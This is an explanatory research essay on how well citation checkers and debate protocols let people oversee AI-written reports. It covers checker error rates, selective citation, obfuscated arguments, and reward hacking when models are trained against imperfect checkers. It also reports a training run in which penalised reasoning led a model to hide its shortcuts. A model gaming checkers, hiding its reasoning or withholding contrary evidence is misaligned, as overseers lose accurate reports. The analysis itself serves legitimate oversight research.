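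Legal citations were much harder to check in *GANDR* (2026). Two annotators with legal training sorted claims into four classes, with a kappa of 0.85. On the 131 claims they agreed on, the checker chose the same class only 46% of the time, with a kappa of 0.28. It often recognised that a claim lacked proper support but misclassified the fault. It could still be good enough for flagging citations to look at, but not for deciding automatically how to repair them.

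Checkers can be too lenient as well as too strict. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), researchers and a language model agreed on whether a claim was fully supported 69% of the time, and the model accepted the claim in 85% of the disagreements. Much of the disagreement came from one system whose claims were hard to interpret, and agreement rose to 75% without it. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) found both tendencies. Its three checkers agreed with human annotators on 80 to 95% of claims. GPT-5.2 flagged as overstated 12 claims that an annotator was willing to accept, while Grok 4.1 Fast was more lenient, so no fixed adjustment would correct all the checkers.

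Errors in opposite directions can cancel out when the aim is only to estimate an overall rate. In *LLMpedia* (2026), experts reviewed 99 of a model's verdicts, 33 from each of three classes. They disagreed with a number of individual verdicts, but their total for "supported" was 37, close to the model's 33. This is encouraging, but it may not hold elsewhere. In the imaginary report with 1,000 citations, AttrScore's 37 misses are too few to offset its 92 false alarms, because the report has many more supported citations than unsupported ones.

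### When to use checkers and when to use people

The main argument for checkers is their low cost. Do Rosario and Atef put the price of checking 1,000 claims at about $0.05 with Jev and $8.93 with GPT-6 Astra. Human labels for the same number would cost about $1,000, based on the price of about $1 per label in a 2023 study cited by Yue and colleagues. A checker can also check every citation in every report, and its verdicts are broadly similar each time, though 10 to 14% changed in Cochran's reruns.

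An error-prone checker can still save a reviewer a lot of work. At its SciFact error rates, AttrScore would flag 135 of the 1,000 citations in the imaginary report, and 43 of those would be bad. A reviewer who read 135 citations at random would find about 11 bad ones. Checkers are most useful for the clearest cases. Among the 35% of claims on which Jev was most confident, it passed only 2.1% of the unsupported ones, compared with 23.2% overall. But Jev also gave ten wrong verdicts with complete certainty, so high-confidence verdicts still need spot checks.

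Human labels are the only way to find out how often a checker is wrong on the material at hand. Goo and colleagues' checkers had known error rates, but on a different kind of text from the one they were used on, and Cochran's had a fault that only people noticed. Comparing several checkers can't replace human labels, because they can all make the same mistake. People disagree about entailment too, but in these studies trained annotators usually agreed with each other more than a checker agreed with them. New labels are even more important if developers have used the checker to train the system, because the checker's error rate may have changed.

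If 8% of a system's citations are unsupported, people can estimate that rate to within about 2.4 percentage points by labeling 500 citations at random, for roughly $500 and without a checker. They can also use those labels to test a checker. About 460 of the citations would be supported, which is enough to measure the checker's false alarms well. Only about 40 would be unsupported, so if the checker catches half of them, its catch rate can be measured only to within about 15 points. To measure the catch rate to within 5 points, people would have to label nearly 5,000 citations.

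## From supported sentences to a justified conclusion

Suppose every citation in the forty-page report on drug X passes an entailment check. The doctor who commissioned the report still has to decide whether to believe its conclusion that the drug saves lives. The full argument for relying on the check has six premises.

1. The cited passages are authentic.
2. The checker judges correctly whether each passage supports its sentence.
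3. The sources are right.
4. The cited evidence is a fair sample of all the evidence.
5. The conclusion follows from the supported sentences.
6. The overseer draws the right inference from the results of the check.

If all six premises hold, an overseer who sees the sentences pass can reasonably accept the conclusion. Software can confirm that passages are authentic by fetching the documents and searching them for the quoted words. Checkers can assess support only roughly, and their error rates vary with the kind of text. An entailment check provides no evidence for the other four premises.

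A claim that its source entails is only as reliable as that source, and agreement between sources helps only if they are independent. Suppose three websites each give the correct dose of a drug 90% of the time. If each website's dose comes from separate data, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.1³, or one in a thousand. If two of them copied the third, the chance is still one in ten. In either case, a report can cite all three websites, and all three citations will pass a check of whether the source supports the claim.

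### Two positive trials out of ten

Suppose researchers have run ten trials of drug X, all of the same design. If the drug works, each trial has a 60% chance of a positive result. If it doesn't, each has a 10% chance of a false positive. An author cites two positive trials, and a reader who takes them at face value multiplies their likelihood ratios:

(0.6 / 0.1)² = 36.

This would be correct if the author had picked the two trials without knowing their results. But suppose the author would cite two positive trials whenever at least two exist. The reader then learns only that at least two of the ten were positive. The probability of that is

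1 − 0.4¹⁰ − 10 × 0.6 × 0.4⁹ ≈ 0.998 if the drug works;

1 − 0.9¹⁰ − 10 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.264 if it does not.

The ratio is about 3.8, because an author with this habit could cite two positive trials of a useless drug about one time in four. If the reader learns that the other eight trials were negative, each of them multiplies the original ratio of 36 by 0.4/0.9, and the combined evidence then counts against the drug. The last column of the table assumes that the reader first thought the drug was equally likely to work or not.

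| What the reader knows | What the evidence favours | Probability that the drug works |
|---|---|---|
| The author chose two trials blindly, and both were positive | An effect, 36 to 1 | 97% |
| The author cites two positive trials whenever at least two exist | An effect, 3.8 to 1 | 79% |
| Exactly two of the ten trials were positive | No effect, 18 to 1 | 5% |

Every citation passes the check in all three cases, since the two trials are real and the author reports them accurately. The reader needs to know how many trials there were and how the author chose which ones to cite. If researchers had run thirty trials, the ratio of 3.8 would fall to 1.2, and two positive citations would give the reader almost no information.

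An author can mislead readers without being dishonest. In the muscle-disease literature that Greenberg studied, many authors who cited only the supportive papers may never have heard of the critical ones. Even an author who cites everything in print can mislead readers if journals printed only the positive trials. If a reader knows that there were ten trials and that the author cites every favourable one, seeing only two should make the reader doubt that the drug works, because a drug that works would have produced about six.

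### Verified quotes in debates

Researchers who study oversight have tested how well judges do when an interested party selects authentic quotations for them. In a debate, two AI models argue for opposing answers before a judge who knows less than they do. In a consultancy, one model argues for an answer that is right half the time, and the judge can question the model.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, asked judges two-choice questions about science-fiction stories the judges could not read. Software checked every quotation against the story and marked exact matches as verified, and the researchers told the judges to trust only those. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts.

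| | Human judges | AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 60 | 48 |
| Consultancy | 78 | 54 |
| Debate | 88 | 76 |

The software verified quotations in both debate and consultancy, so verification cannot explain why judges did so much better in debates. The researchers read the transcripts of all 161 cases in which human judges chose the wrong answer. In 74% of the failed consultancies, the judge did not get key evidence from a consultant arguing for the wrong answer. These consultants often quoted lines that seemed to support their answer and avoided lines that would have disproved it. The judge could not tell whether the consultant was hiding contrary evidence or there was none. Judges made an invalid leap of logic in only 4% of the failed consultancies.

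The researchers also made the models more persuasive by generating many drafts and keeping the one most likely to convince a judge. The judges' accuracy then rose in debates but fell in consultancies. If a system faces no opponent, making it more persuasive can make its overseer worse at finding the truth, even if all its quotations are genuine.

Khan and colleagues tested how much the quotations mattered by running three versions of each method with an AI judge, one with only quotations, one with only arguments, and one with both. Accuracy was lowest with only arguments, because models defending the wrong answer could lie more easily. It was highest with only quotations, so the models' own prose helped the wrong side more than the right one. But removing the quotations takes away both the evidence and the check on it, so this comparison does not isolate the value of verifying quotations.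 To measure that, researchers would have to let the models quote freely and hide the verification marks from the judge.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to nine tasks, using only AI judges. In three tasks, the debaters could quote from an article that the judge could not see, and a tool verified the quotations. All but the weakest judge did better after a debate than with no help, but every judge did better still when given the whole article. In text tasks with no article to quote from, judges weaker than the debaters did little or no better after a debate than when answering alone. This suggests that much of the benefit of debate came from showing judges text they had not seen, although the tasks also differed in other ways.

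A real adviser usually chooses which answer to defend. Kenton and colleagues studied consultancies in which the model argued for the answer it had selected as correct. Judges were about as easily convinced when that answer was wrong as when it was right. When an opponent argued against the model, judges were much better at noticing when its answer was wrong, but they also rejected more right answers.

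Tests based on stories don't involve unreliable sources, because a story can't be wrong about its own plot. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used scientific claims about COVID-19 instead. Its 68 human judges, half with mainstream views on the disease and half sceptical, assessed each claim before and after discussing it with GPT-4o, which cited reference sources for its arguments. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy.

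In 140 of the consultancies, the judge began with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one. Judges abandoned the right answer in 50.7% of them. In another 83, the judge began with the wrong answer and the consultant argued for the right one, and judges switched in 74.7% of them. A correct consultant was therefore only about one and a half times as likely as an incorrect one to change a judge's mind. All the consultants could cite sources, so we cannot tell from this study how much the citations contributed.

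The judges' confidence was also a poor guide to whether they were right. The researchers measured it with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a person's stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 if the person was right and 0 if not. A lower score is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies, so after consultancies they would have scored better by saying 50% every time.

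### When the conclusion does not follow

Suppose a report argues that drug X is dangerous and cites a hospital's records for two sentences: 35% of patients who took the drug survived, and 79% of those who did not take it survived. Both sentences are true and follow from the records. But the full records might look like this.

| | Survived, took drug X | Survived, did not |
|---|---|---|
| Mild illness | 90 of 100 (90%) | 850 of 1,000 (85%) |
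| Severe illness | 300 of 1,000 (30%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |
| All patients | 390 of 1,100 (35%) | 870 of 1,100 (79%) |

Patients who took the drug did better in both groups. Their overall survival was worse because doctors had given the drug mostly to people who were severely ill. Both cited sentences would pass an entailment check. But the conclusion also requires the premise that the patients who took the drug were otherwise like those who did not, and no source would support that. A check for every missing premise, like the one VeriCoT applies to written reasoning, could reveal that this one is missing.

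A conclusion can also depend on too many sentences. Suppose it needs 30, each of which is 95% likely to be supported. If the sentences are independent, the chance that all 30 are supported is

0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.21.

For this chance to reach 90%, each sentence would have to be about 99.65% likely to be supported. Errors in a real report tend to occur together, which makes a report with no errors more likely than this calculation implies. If the sentences were always either all supported or all unsupported, the chance would be 95%. But the doctor can't tell from an average score which case applies.

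The structure of the argument also matters. If the conclusion needs only five of the 30 sentences, the chance that all five are supported is 77%. If either of two separate sets of five would be enough, the chance that at least one set is fully supported rises to about 95%. Two reports with the same share of supported sentences can therefore deserve very different levels of confidence, and the doctor has to trace which sentences each conclusion depends on to tell them apart.

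Even checking every inference may not be practical for long arguments. In 2020, researchers testing debate with human debaters described the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a dishonest debater can build an argument with a fatal error that neither side can locate. For example, suppose both debaters know that drug X does not lower deaths, but neither knows whether it thins the blood. The dishonest debater makes two claims.

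- Drug X thins the blood.
- If drug X thins the blood, it lowers deaths.

Together the claims entail that the drug lowers deaths. Since that is false, at least one of them must be false, and exactly one is if we read "if" as logicians do. The honest debater cannot say which. The dishonest debater can then defend each claim with a similar pair, and do the same for each new claim. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, of which exactly one is false. A perfect check would pass 99.9% of them, and a judge who perfectly checks ten at random has about a 1% chance of finding the false one.

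The debaters built arguments like this for all the physics questions they were studying. An honest argument can look much the same to a judge, because it may also be long and contain steps that the honest debater believes from experience but cannot prove to a layperson. The two sides disagree about whether there is probably a mistake somewhere, and nearly every step the judge examines is fine. If both sides had to write out their whole argument in advance, software could check all of it, but only if the argument were short enough to write down.

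Citations make such arguments harder to construct, because claims that nobody knows to be true or false seldom have good sources. But a checker would have to be extremely accurate to exploit this. If it caught the one false claim in an argument of about 1,000 claims but also wrongly flagged 1% of the true ones, the judge would see about eleven flags, compared with about ten for an honest argument of the same length. The researchers concluded that people can trust an argument if it is short enough to check in full, or if only many errors would undermine it, as when several independent lines of support lead to its conclusion.

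### When a few fact checks make judgement worse

A judge can also draw the wrong conclusion from an accurate check. In April 2026, one researcher wrote page-long descriptions of three fictional continents with the help of an AI model and generated 106 questions about them. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, debated each question, one defending the right answer and the other a plausible wrong one. The judge had not seen the descriptions but could ask another model whether they supported a statement. The table gives the percentage of debates won by the copy defending the wrong answer, for each number of statements the judge could check.

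| Judge | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.9 | 8.8 | 9.4 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 18.6 | 21.4 | 26.1 | 23.0 | not tested |

Both judges did worse with one, two or five checks than with none. The researcher read the debates in which a judge had been right without checks and wrong with them. In about 60% of the larger judge's cases, the judge had checked a true or roughly true statement by the honest side, and the checking model had answered no. For example, the judge asked whether the text stated that a government had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text mentioned the payment but did not mention a dispute, so the answer should have been "not addressed".

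The other common mistake accounted for about 80% of such cases with the smaller judge. The judge checked a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest side, received confirmation that it was true, and took this as a reason to believe that side. A statement that would be true whichever answer was right has a likelihood ratio of 1, so confirming it should not change the judge's opinion. An overseer makes the same mistake by trusting a report's conclusion because its background sentences all have good citations.

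We can learn only a limited amount from this experiment because the larger judge was right 98% of the time without any checks, even though it knew nothing about the places being debated. The honest arguments must usually have been recognisable from their wording or logic, so checks could hardly improve the judge's accuracy but could lower it a lot. The result for 20 checks also comes from only 39 debates, compared with 318 for each of the other settings. At the error rate without checks, we would expect the dishonest side to win fewer than one of those 39. Using 20 checks therefore undid the harm caused by using only a few, but there is no evidence that it was better than using none.

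### How citations affect readers' trust

Most readers don't check citations and see only that an answer has them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people each ask a chatbot ten questions and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. Each group saw answers with either no citations, one or five. Some people saw links that a search engine had returned for the answer, while others saw random links taken from earlier participants' questions. Citations raised trust, but five raised it no more than one did. According to the researchers, even random links raised trust, though less than the search engine's links did.

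Participants could hover over a citation to see its web address, but they did this for only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, or about 10%. Their average trust was 7.55 for answers where they had hovered over random citations and 7.73 for answers with no citations, a difference small enough to be chance. Seeing the addresses may have cancelled the effect of the random citations, or people who already distrusted an answer may have been more likely to look.

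The effect of citations is also less certain than it seems. The test that compared zero, one and five citations treated 3,040 ratings as independent, although each person had given about ten of them. The software searched for even the relevant links after ChatGPT had written the answer, so participants were rewarding a feature that had played no part in producing what they read.

A much larger set of votes gave a similar result. In the spring of 2025, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, collected more than 12,000 votes from people who had compared two anonymous answers to their own question, both from models that could usually search the web. A language model sorted the citations in about 800 of the conversations by whether the page supported the claim, was irrelevant to it, or contradicted it. The researchers then estimated how strongly each type was associated with winning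 the vote. The coefficient was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones, which means that a one-unit difference on the standardised scale multiplies the odds of winning by e^0.29 ≈ 1.34 and e^0.27 ≈ 1.31. Contradicting citations had no significant association with winning.

The researchers stress that these are correlations. Users also preferred longer answers, which probably contain more citations of every type, so length may account for part of both coefficients. Users may also prefer an answer without believing it. It is reasonable to trust an answer with sources more, since a system that has searched is more likely to be up to date. But if readers respond to the presence of a citation, their preferences do not reward systems for citing sources that support the claim.

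Readers are also worse at noticing omissions than errors. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed 800 people a moral judgement about a scene, with reasoning written by a model. They left some of the reasoning intact and introduced a single type of flaw into the rest.

| Reasoning | Readers who reported an error (%) | Agreement with the verdict (1–7) | Trust in the system (1–7) |
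|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 15.5 | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| A key step left out | 39.4 | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| A contradiction added | 69.0 | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| An invented detail added | 66.3 | 3.38 | 2.22 |

When the reasoning was intact, 15.5% of readers still reported an error. Omissions raised that rate by only 24 percentage points, while each of the other two flaws raised it by over 50. AI models given the same task were also much worse at detecting omissions than the other two flaws. These omissions were missing steps in an argument, which readers could in principle notice from the text. When an author never mentions a contrary trial, the text has no visible gap, so readers would presumably notice the omission even less often.

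### Critics who look for missing evidence

The usual remedy for selective evidence is to have someone look for evidence on the other side. An overseer could give the report to a second model and reward it for finding evidence that the author left out. In the example of the ten trials, each negative trial that this critic finds divides the odds in favour of the drug by 2.25 (0.9/0.4). Finding one lowers the odds from 36:1 to 16:1, but for a reader who takes the citations at face value, the critic must find five of the eight missing trials before the odds turn against the drug.

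A critic that finds nothing also provides information, if it is good at searching. Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 50% chance that important contrary evidence exists. If the critic would find such evidence 90% of the time when it exists, and finds none, the probability drops to 9%. If the critic would find it only 30% of the time, the probability is still 41%. Judges who questioned a single consultant lacked this information, because the consultant had no reason to reveal evidence against its own position.

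*When does debate help a weak judge?*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, measured what an independent critic adds. A strong model solved a programming or logic problem and defended its solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In some runs the judge also heard from a critic, a second copy of the strong model that could agree or disagree with the solution. The critic raised the judge's macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for correct and incorrect solutions, by 14 to 16 points in three pairs of models and made almost no difference in the other two. When the critic helped, it did so mainly by stopping judges from accepting wrong solutions.

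In one case, a program had to build a tree with a given number of nodes and a given total for the sizes of its branches. The judge accepted the solution after trying the sample inputs. The critic then pointed out that a tree with three nodes must have a total of at least 5, so the program was wrong to treat a total of 3 as possible. The judge verified this and rejected the solution. In another case, the critic correctly said that a program failed when the input was zero. The judge dismissed the objection by citing a nonexistent line of code that supposedly handled zero.

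In the two pairs where the critic didn't help, it was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The judges in these pairs also checked less for themselves when a critic was present. One judge had verified 82% of its correct verdicts itself without a critic, but only 31% with one. In the pairs where the critic did help, further rounds of argument after its first message made almost no difference.

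Elasky and colleagues point out that their results may not carry over to problems without a definite answer. Their judges also had the whole problem and the whole solution in front of them, unlike readers of a research report, so the critic only had to point out a flaw that was already visible. A critic of the report on drug X would have to find documents that the author left out, and it may use the same search engine as the author and miss the same documents.

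### Scoring coverage as well as precision

A check on citations measures precision, the share of cited sentences that their sources support. An overseer can also measure coverage:

coverage = required pieces of evidence that the report deals with / all required pieces of evidence.

If the report cites two of the ten trials, both accurately, its precision is 100% and its coverage is 20%. Selective citation lowers coverage but can leave precision unchanged.

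In *CliniCARE-Bench*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to 750 questions about real hospital records. For each type of question, clinicians helped specify in advance the parts of the record a system had to consult and the four to eleven findings it had to report. The system had to answer yes or no, or say that the data were insufficient or medically ambiguous.

One type of question asks whether a patient's kidneys were injured within 48 hours after a CT scan. The sign is a rise in creatinine, a waste product in the blood, of at least 0.3 mg/dL or to at least one and a half times the patient's normal level. To answer no, a system needs the normal level and at least two later readings, none showing such a rise. A system that finds only one reading can write "creatinine was normal twelve hours after the scan" and pass an entailment check, because the cited record supports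 that sentence. But one reading cannot rule out a later rise, so the right answer is that the data are insufficient.

The 16 systems tested gave the right answer in 65.3 to 76.1% of cases. When the researchers excluded right answers reached through a prohibited shortcut, the scores fell by 4.8 to 14.8 percentage points and the ranking changed. For the worst-affected system, about one in five right answers involved such a shortcut. These results show how often a right answer can follow a poor investigation, although shortcuts are different from gaps in coverage. All the systems were also too reluctant to say that a question had no definite answer. Three AI models produced the reference answers. After calibrating the method on a sample, clinicians decided only the 11 cases in which all three models disagreed, so systems built on those models may have had an advantage.

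Coverage is harder to measure than precision because someone has to specify the required evidence. Clinicians can list it for a familiar type of question about a single patient. For a medical treatment, a public register of trials may provide part of the list. For an open research question, there may be no list, and a checker that compiles one could miss the same evidence that the author overlooked.

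It is sometimes possible to estimate how much is missing without knowing what it is. Suppose two independent searches for trials of drug X find eight and six trials, with four in common. The second search found half of the trials that the first had found. If it also found half of all trials, there are about 12 altogether:

8 × 6 / 4 = 12.

The two searches found ten different trials between them, so about two are probably missing. The estimate will be too low if both searches tend to find the same prominent papers, which is likely if they use the same index. The doctor still has a reason to look further before accepting a report that cites only two trials.

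## What happens when models are trained to pass the check

Developers can use a checker's verdicts as a reward in training as well as a measurement, but doing so changes the text that the checker has to judge. In reinforcement learning, a model makes several attempts at a task, software scores them, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. *ATTRICITE* (2026) uses this method to train a small model to find the paper that an author cited in a given passage. The model makes eight attempts per passage, and the software compares each with the rest of its group. The usual formula is

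advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

Suppose a model writes eight answers about drug X, and a checker accepts two (reward 1) and rejects six (reward 0). Subtracting the average reward (0.25) and dividing by the standard deviation (0.43) gives each accepted answer an advantage of about 1.7 and each rejected one about −0.6. If one accepted answer is unsupported and the checker missed this, training reinforces it as much as the good one.

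### How the score can rise while support stays flat

Suppose a model writes 1,000 cited claims before training and another 1,000 after. Both times, the checker accepts 95% of supported claims, 5% of plainly unsupported ones, and 70% of near misses, which are unsupported claims that closely resemble the passages they cite.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Supported claims | 700 | 700 |
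| Plainly unsupported claims | 240 | 40 |
| Near misses | 60 | 260 |
| Claims the checker accepts | 719 | 849 |
| Unsupported claims it catches | 246 of 300 (82%) | 116 of 300 (39%) |

The score rises from 72% to 85%, but the share of supported claims is still 70%. The standard correction for the checker's original error rates no longer works after training. Before training, it gives the true share of unsupported claims, (0.281 − 0.05) / (0.82 − 0.05) = 0.30. After training, it gives (0.151 − 0.05) / (0.82 − 0.05) = 0.13, less than half the true share.

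*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) analyses this process mathematically. The reward depends only on p, the share of answers the checker accepts. If q is the share of accepted answers that are wrong, the share of all answers that are both accepted and correct is p(1 − q). In the table, p rises from 0.719 to 0.849 and q from 0.075 to 0.217, so p(1 − q) stays at 0.665. If q had risen further, correctness would have fallen while the score rose. This would be reward hacking, in which a model scores better on a measure while doing worse at what the measure stands for. Moya and colleagues also find that the process can reinforce itself. When more of the accepted answers are wrong, training pushes the model harder towards such answers, other things being equal.

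How often a checker errs matters less than whether the model can learn to produce the errors, according to Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies. Random errors mostly slow learning, roughly by the factor

J = recall + specificity − 1,

which is 0.95 + 0.82 − 1 = 0.77 for the checker in the table before training. In one experiment that the survey describes, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the maths questions, and the model still reached 72% accuracy, compared with 76% when all the rewards were right. Near misses are different because they have something in common that a model can learn. A checker can also lose accuracy simply because it faces a better writer. One checker in the survey rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a stronger one.

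### Citation support as a training reward

Researchers have trained models to cite sources since WebGPT, which learned from people's preferences between cited answers (*Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, 2026). The best early evidence on whether citations support claims comes from GopherCite, a DeepMind system. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes how it answered each question with a claim and a word-for-word quotation from a web page. Human raters judged whether the answer was plausible and whether the quotation was enough to convince them that all of it was true. A second model learned to predict the raters' preferences, and its predictions served as the reward.

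Menick and colleagues then had people rate the answers, so their results don't depend on the reward model's scores. Reinforcement learning raised the share of answers that were both plausible and supported from 50.4% to 60.9% on 115 short factual questions, and from 36.4% to 46.3% on 121 questions that needed explanations. Each figure has a margin of error of 7 to 8 points, so neither gain is conclusive alone, but together they are fairly convincing. Generating 64 answers to each short question and keeping the one the reward model scored highest raised the share even more, from 50.4% to 80.0%, without any reinforcement learning.

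There was also a possible problem with answers to the explanatory questions. When the reinforcement-trained model generated more candidates for the reward model to choose from, people found fewer of the chosen answers plausible.

Menick and colleagues warned that a supported answer is not necessarily true. On a set of questions built around common misconceptions, raters judged 59.3% of the answers plausible and supported, but only 22.2% truthful and informative. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, the system answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. The task was partly to blame, because few web pages deny that the drink gives people wings, and a truthful answer would have had no quotation to support it. Menick and colleagues added that a quotation could be cherry-picked, and that they had not tried to ensure that it reflected the model's actual reason for its answer. The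 system wrote its claim before its quotation, although it had the documents available throughout.

Later researchers replaced the human raters with automatic ones. In *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback* (2023), Roit, Ferret and colleagues rewarded a model directly for writing summaries that were entailed by the article. Human evaluators found the summaries considerably more faithful, more concise and better at selecting the important points. Roit and colleagues also watched for summaries becoming less informative or copying more of the article, since a model can satisfy an entailment check by claiming less.

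For research reports, *DR Tulu* (2025) splits an answer into claims and has a language model score the snippets cited for each one as giving full support (1), partial support (0.5) or none (0). It judges all the snippets cited for a claim together, asks whether claims without citations needed one, and adds a reward for citation numbers that lead to a retrieved document. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) combines support and format in fixed proportions:

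citation reward = 0.6 × support + 0.4 × format.

If both parts run from 0 to 1, a report with perfectly formatted citations that support nothing still earns 0.4. This does little harm if every attempt at a question earns the same 0.4, because training responds only to differences between those attempts. A loose definition of support could matter more. The judge's instructions allow "fully supported" when the passage backs most of the information in a statement, though they add that the matching parts should be almost identical. A judge following these instructions could give full marks to a long sentence with one unsupported detail.

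*ATTRICITE* rewards its model for choosing the paper that the published author cited, as a proxy for identifying the right source. This requires no checker, but the model learns from authors who, at least in medicine, get about one quotation in six wrong.

Rewards that count citations without checking the sources are riskier still. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) compared open models before and after the training that turns them into assistants. The share of fabrications was 4.8% before this training and 56.7% after it. Asking for citations raised fabrication sharply in the trained models but not in the three original models without this training. A simple scoring model given only surface features of the citations scored the trained models' answers higher 86% of the time, largely because they contained more citations. Naboulsi considers reward hacking possible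 but unproven, since the trained models may have been following the instruction to cite. Settling the question would require changing the reward during training, which the study did not do.

### Scores from a weak grader

The clearest recent evidence that a model's score can rise faster than the quality of its answers comes from training with rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a good answer should meet. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions. A grader decided whether each answer met each criterion, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. Some runs used a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and others used a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three leading models from different companies judged the same answers, but their judgments did not affect training.

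During training with the weak grader, the reward rose sharply, while the panel's scores rose much less and then levelled off. Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria the model had just begun to get credit for, and counted a credit as wrong if all three panel members rejected it.

| Grader used in training | Wrong new credits, medicine | Wrong new credits, science |
|---|---|---|
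| Weak | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The panel consists of models and could be wrong, though its members agreed with human experts about as well as experts agree with each other. Counting a credit as a mistake only when all three members reject it tends to lower the percentages, but they may still overstate what the model learned. A grader that marks similar answers "met" at some times and "not met" at others will give some new credits by chance, and many of these will be mistakes. Some of the strong grader's 15 to 28% would therefore appear even if the model had learned nothing about the grader's errors. The increase under the weak grader is harder to explain by chance.

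Mahmoud and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 explain each case in which the grader wrongly gave credit. In 21.1% of these cases, the grader had accepted an answer that was on the right topic but did not make the required claim. Citation checkers can make the same mistake, and they can also make another common one, which is to give credit when only part of a criterion is met.

The effect should be in the same direction for citation checking, but probably not the same size. A citation checker compares a claim with a passage, which is a narrower task than deciding whether a medical answer meets a criterion. But the medical rubrics were fixed in advance, whereas a model writing a cited report chooses both the claims and the passages, so it has more freedom to adapt to the checker.

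Even with a strong grader, training made some aspects of the answers worse. When the panel could see the rubric, it preferred the medical model trained under the strong grader to the original model on 85.8% of questions, but without the rubric it preferred the original on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete but longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubric's weight went to things an answer should contain, and little went to errors it should avoid. A reward for citation support has a similar gap, because it doesn't give credit for mentioning contrary evidence or penalize relying on a bad source.

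### A penalty on written reasoning

Training can also change what a model reveals about its methods. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (earning the reward without doing the task as intended) accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often related terms appeared, fell by 61%. But signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

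The 61% is easy to misread because the model apparently wrote much less about shortcuts overall but still mentioned most of them at least once. If the 26% rise reflects the number of shortcuts, for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end. The number the model took without mentioning would have risen from 11 to 46, and the number it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80.

This was a small run, separate from any production model. In a comparable run where the penalty was calculated without access to the reasoning, discussion of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty is a likely cause of the fall.

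Google's result is more about reliance than entailment, and Google did not test citations. Suppose a model researching drug X writes in its reasoning, "I remember a 12% fall in deaths, so I need a page that says so." A checker that penalised unsupported statements in the reasoning could teach the model to leave out this sentence but search in the same way. The overseer would then lose the only visible sign that the citation was post-rationalised, and would need causal tests to detect it. A reward based only on the final report's citations would put no direct pressure on the reasoning, so Google's result is less relevant to that case.

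### The case for training on an imperfect check

Human ratings of GopherCite and of the entailment-trained summaries show that training on an imperfect reward can still improve how well sources support a model's claims. Even the model trained with the weak rubric grader improved on a separate medical benchmark for 200 steps, then lost a quarter of that gain by step 450.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) tests this more directly, using programming tasks. Zhang trained small models on the same tasks with the same computing power, but checked their programs with two different sets of tests. One set had about three tests per task and passed some faulty programs, while the other had about a hundred. The lenient tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points. Yet on new tasks, the model trained with them scored only 0.20 points lower than the other, and both improved with training.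 In the main experiment, nearly half of the wrongly rewarded programs contained real bugs, so the small difference does not mean that the lenient tests' errors were trivial.

The wrongly rewarded programs did not become more common during training, and the models were already writing similar ones beforehand. This may be because each weak set of tests missed a mistake specific to one task, leaving the model little to apply to other tasks. Citation checkers seem to repeat their errors more, regularly missing single wrong details and partial support. The rubric study is therefore probably the better guide for them. Zhang's models were also small, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and trained for only 400 steps.

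Training on a checker's verdicts could therefore be worthwhile for a developer, even though an overseer could not rely on the resulting scores to measure support. In the earlier table, the score would still have overstated the improvement even if training had raised the number of supported claims from 700 to 750.

### Remedies and their costs

**Stronger checkers.** The weak rubric grader produced about seven times as many wrong credits as the strong one. But a checker used in training has to judge every attempt. A run with 10,000 questions, eight answers to each question and 30 claims per answer would need 2.4 million verdicts. At prices from do Rosario and Atef, those would cost about $120 with Jev and $21,400 with GPT-6 Astra.

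**Varied checkers.** Requiring several checkers to agree helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading models used as judges provide only about two independent votes, so using all nine gives much less than nine times the protection of using one. Requiring agreement would also reject more supported claims.

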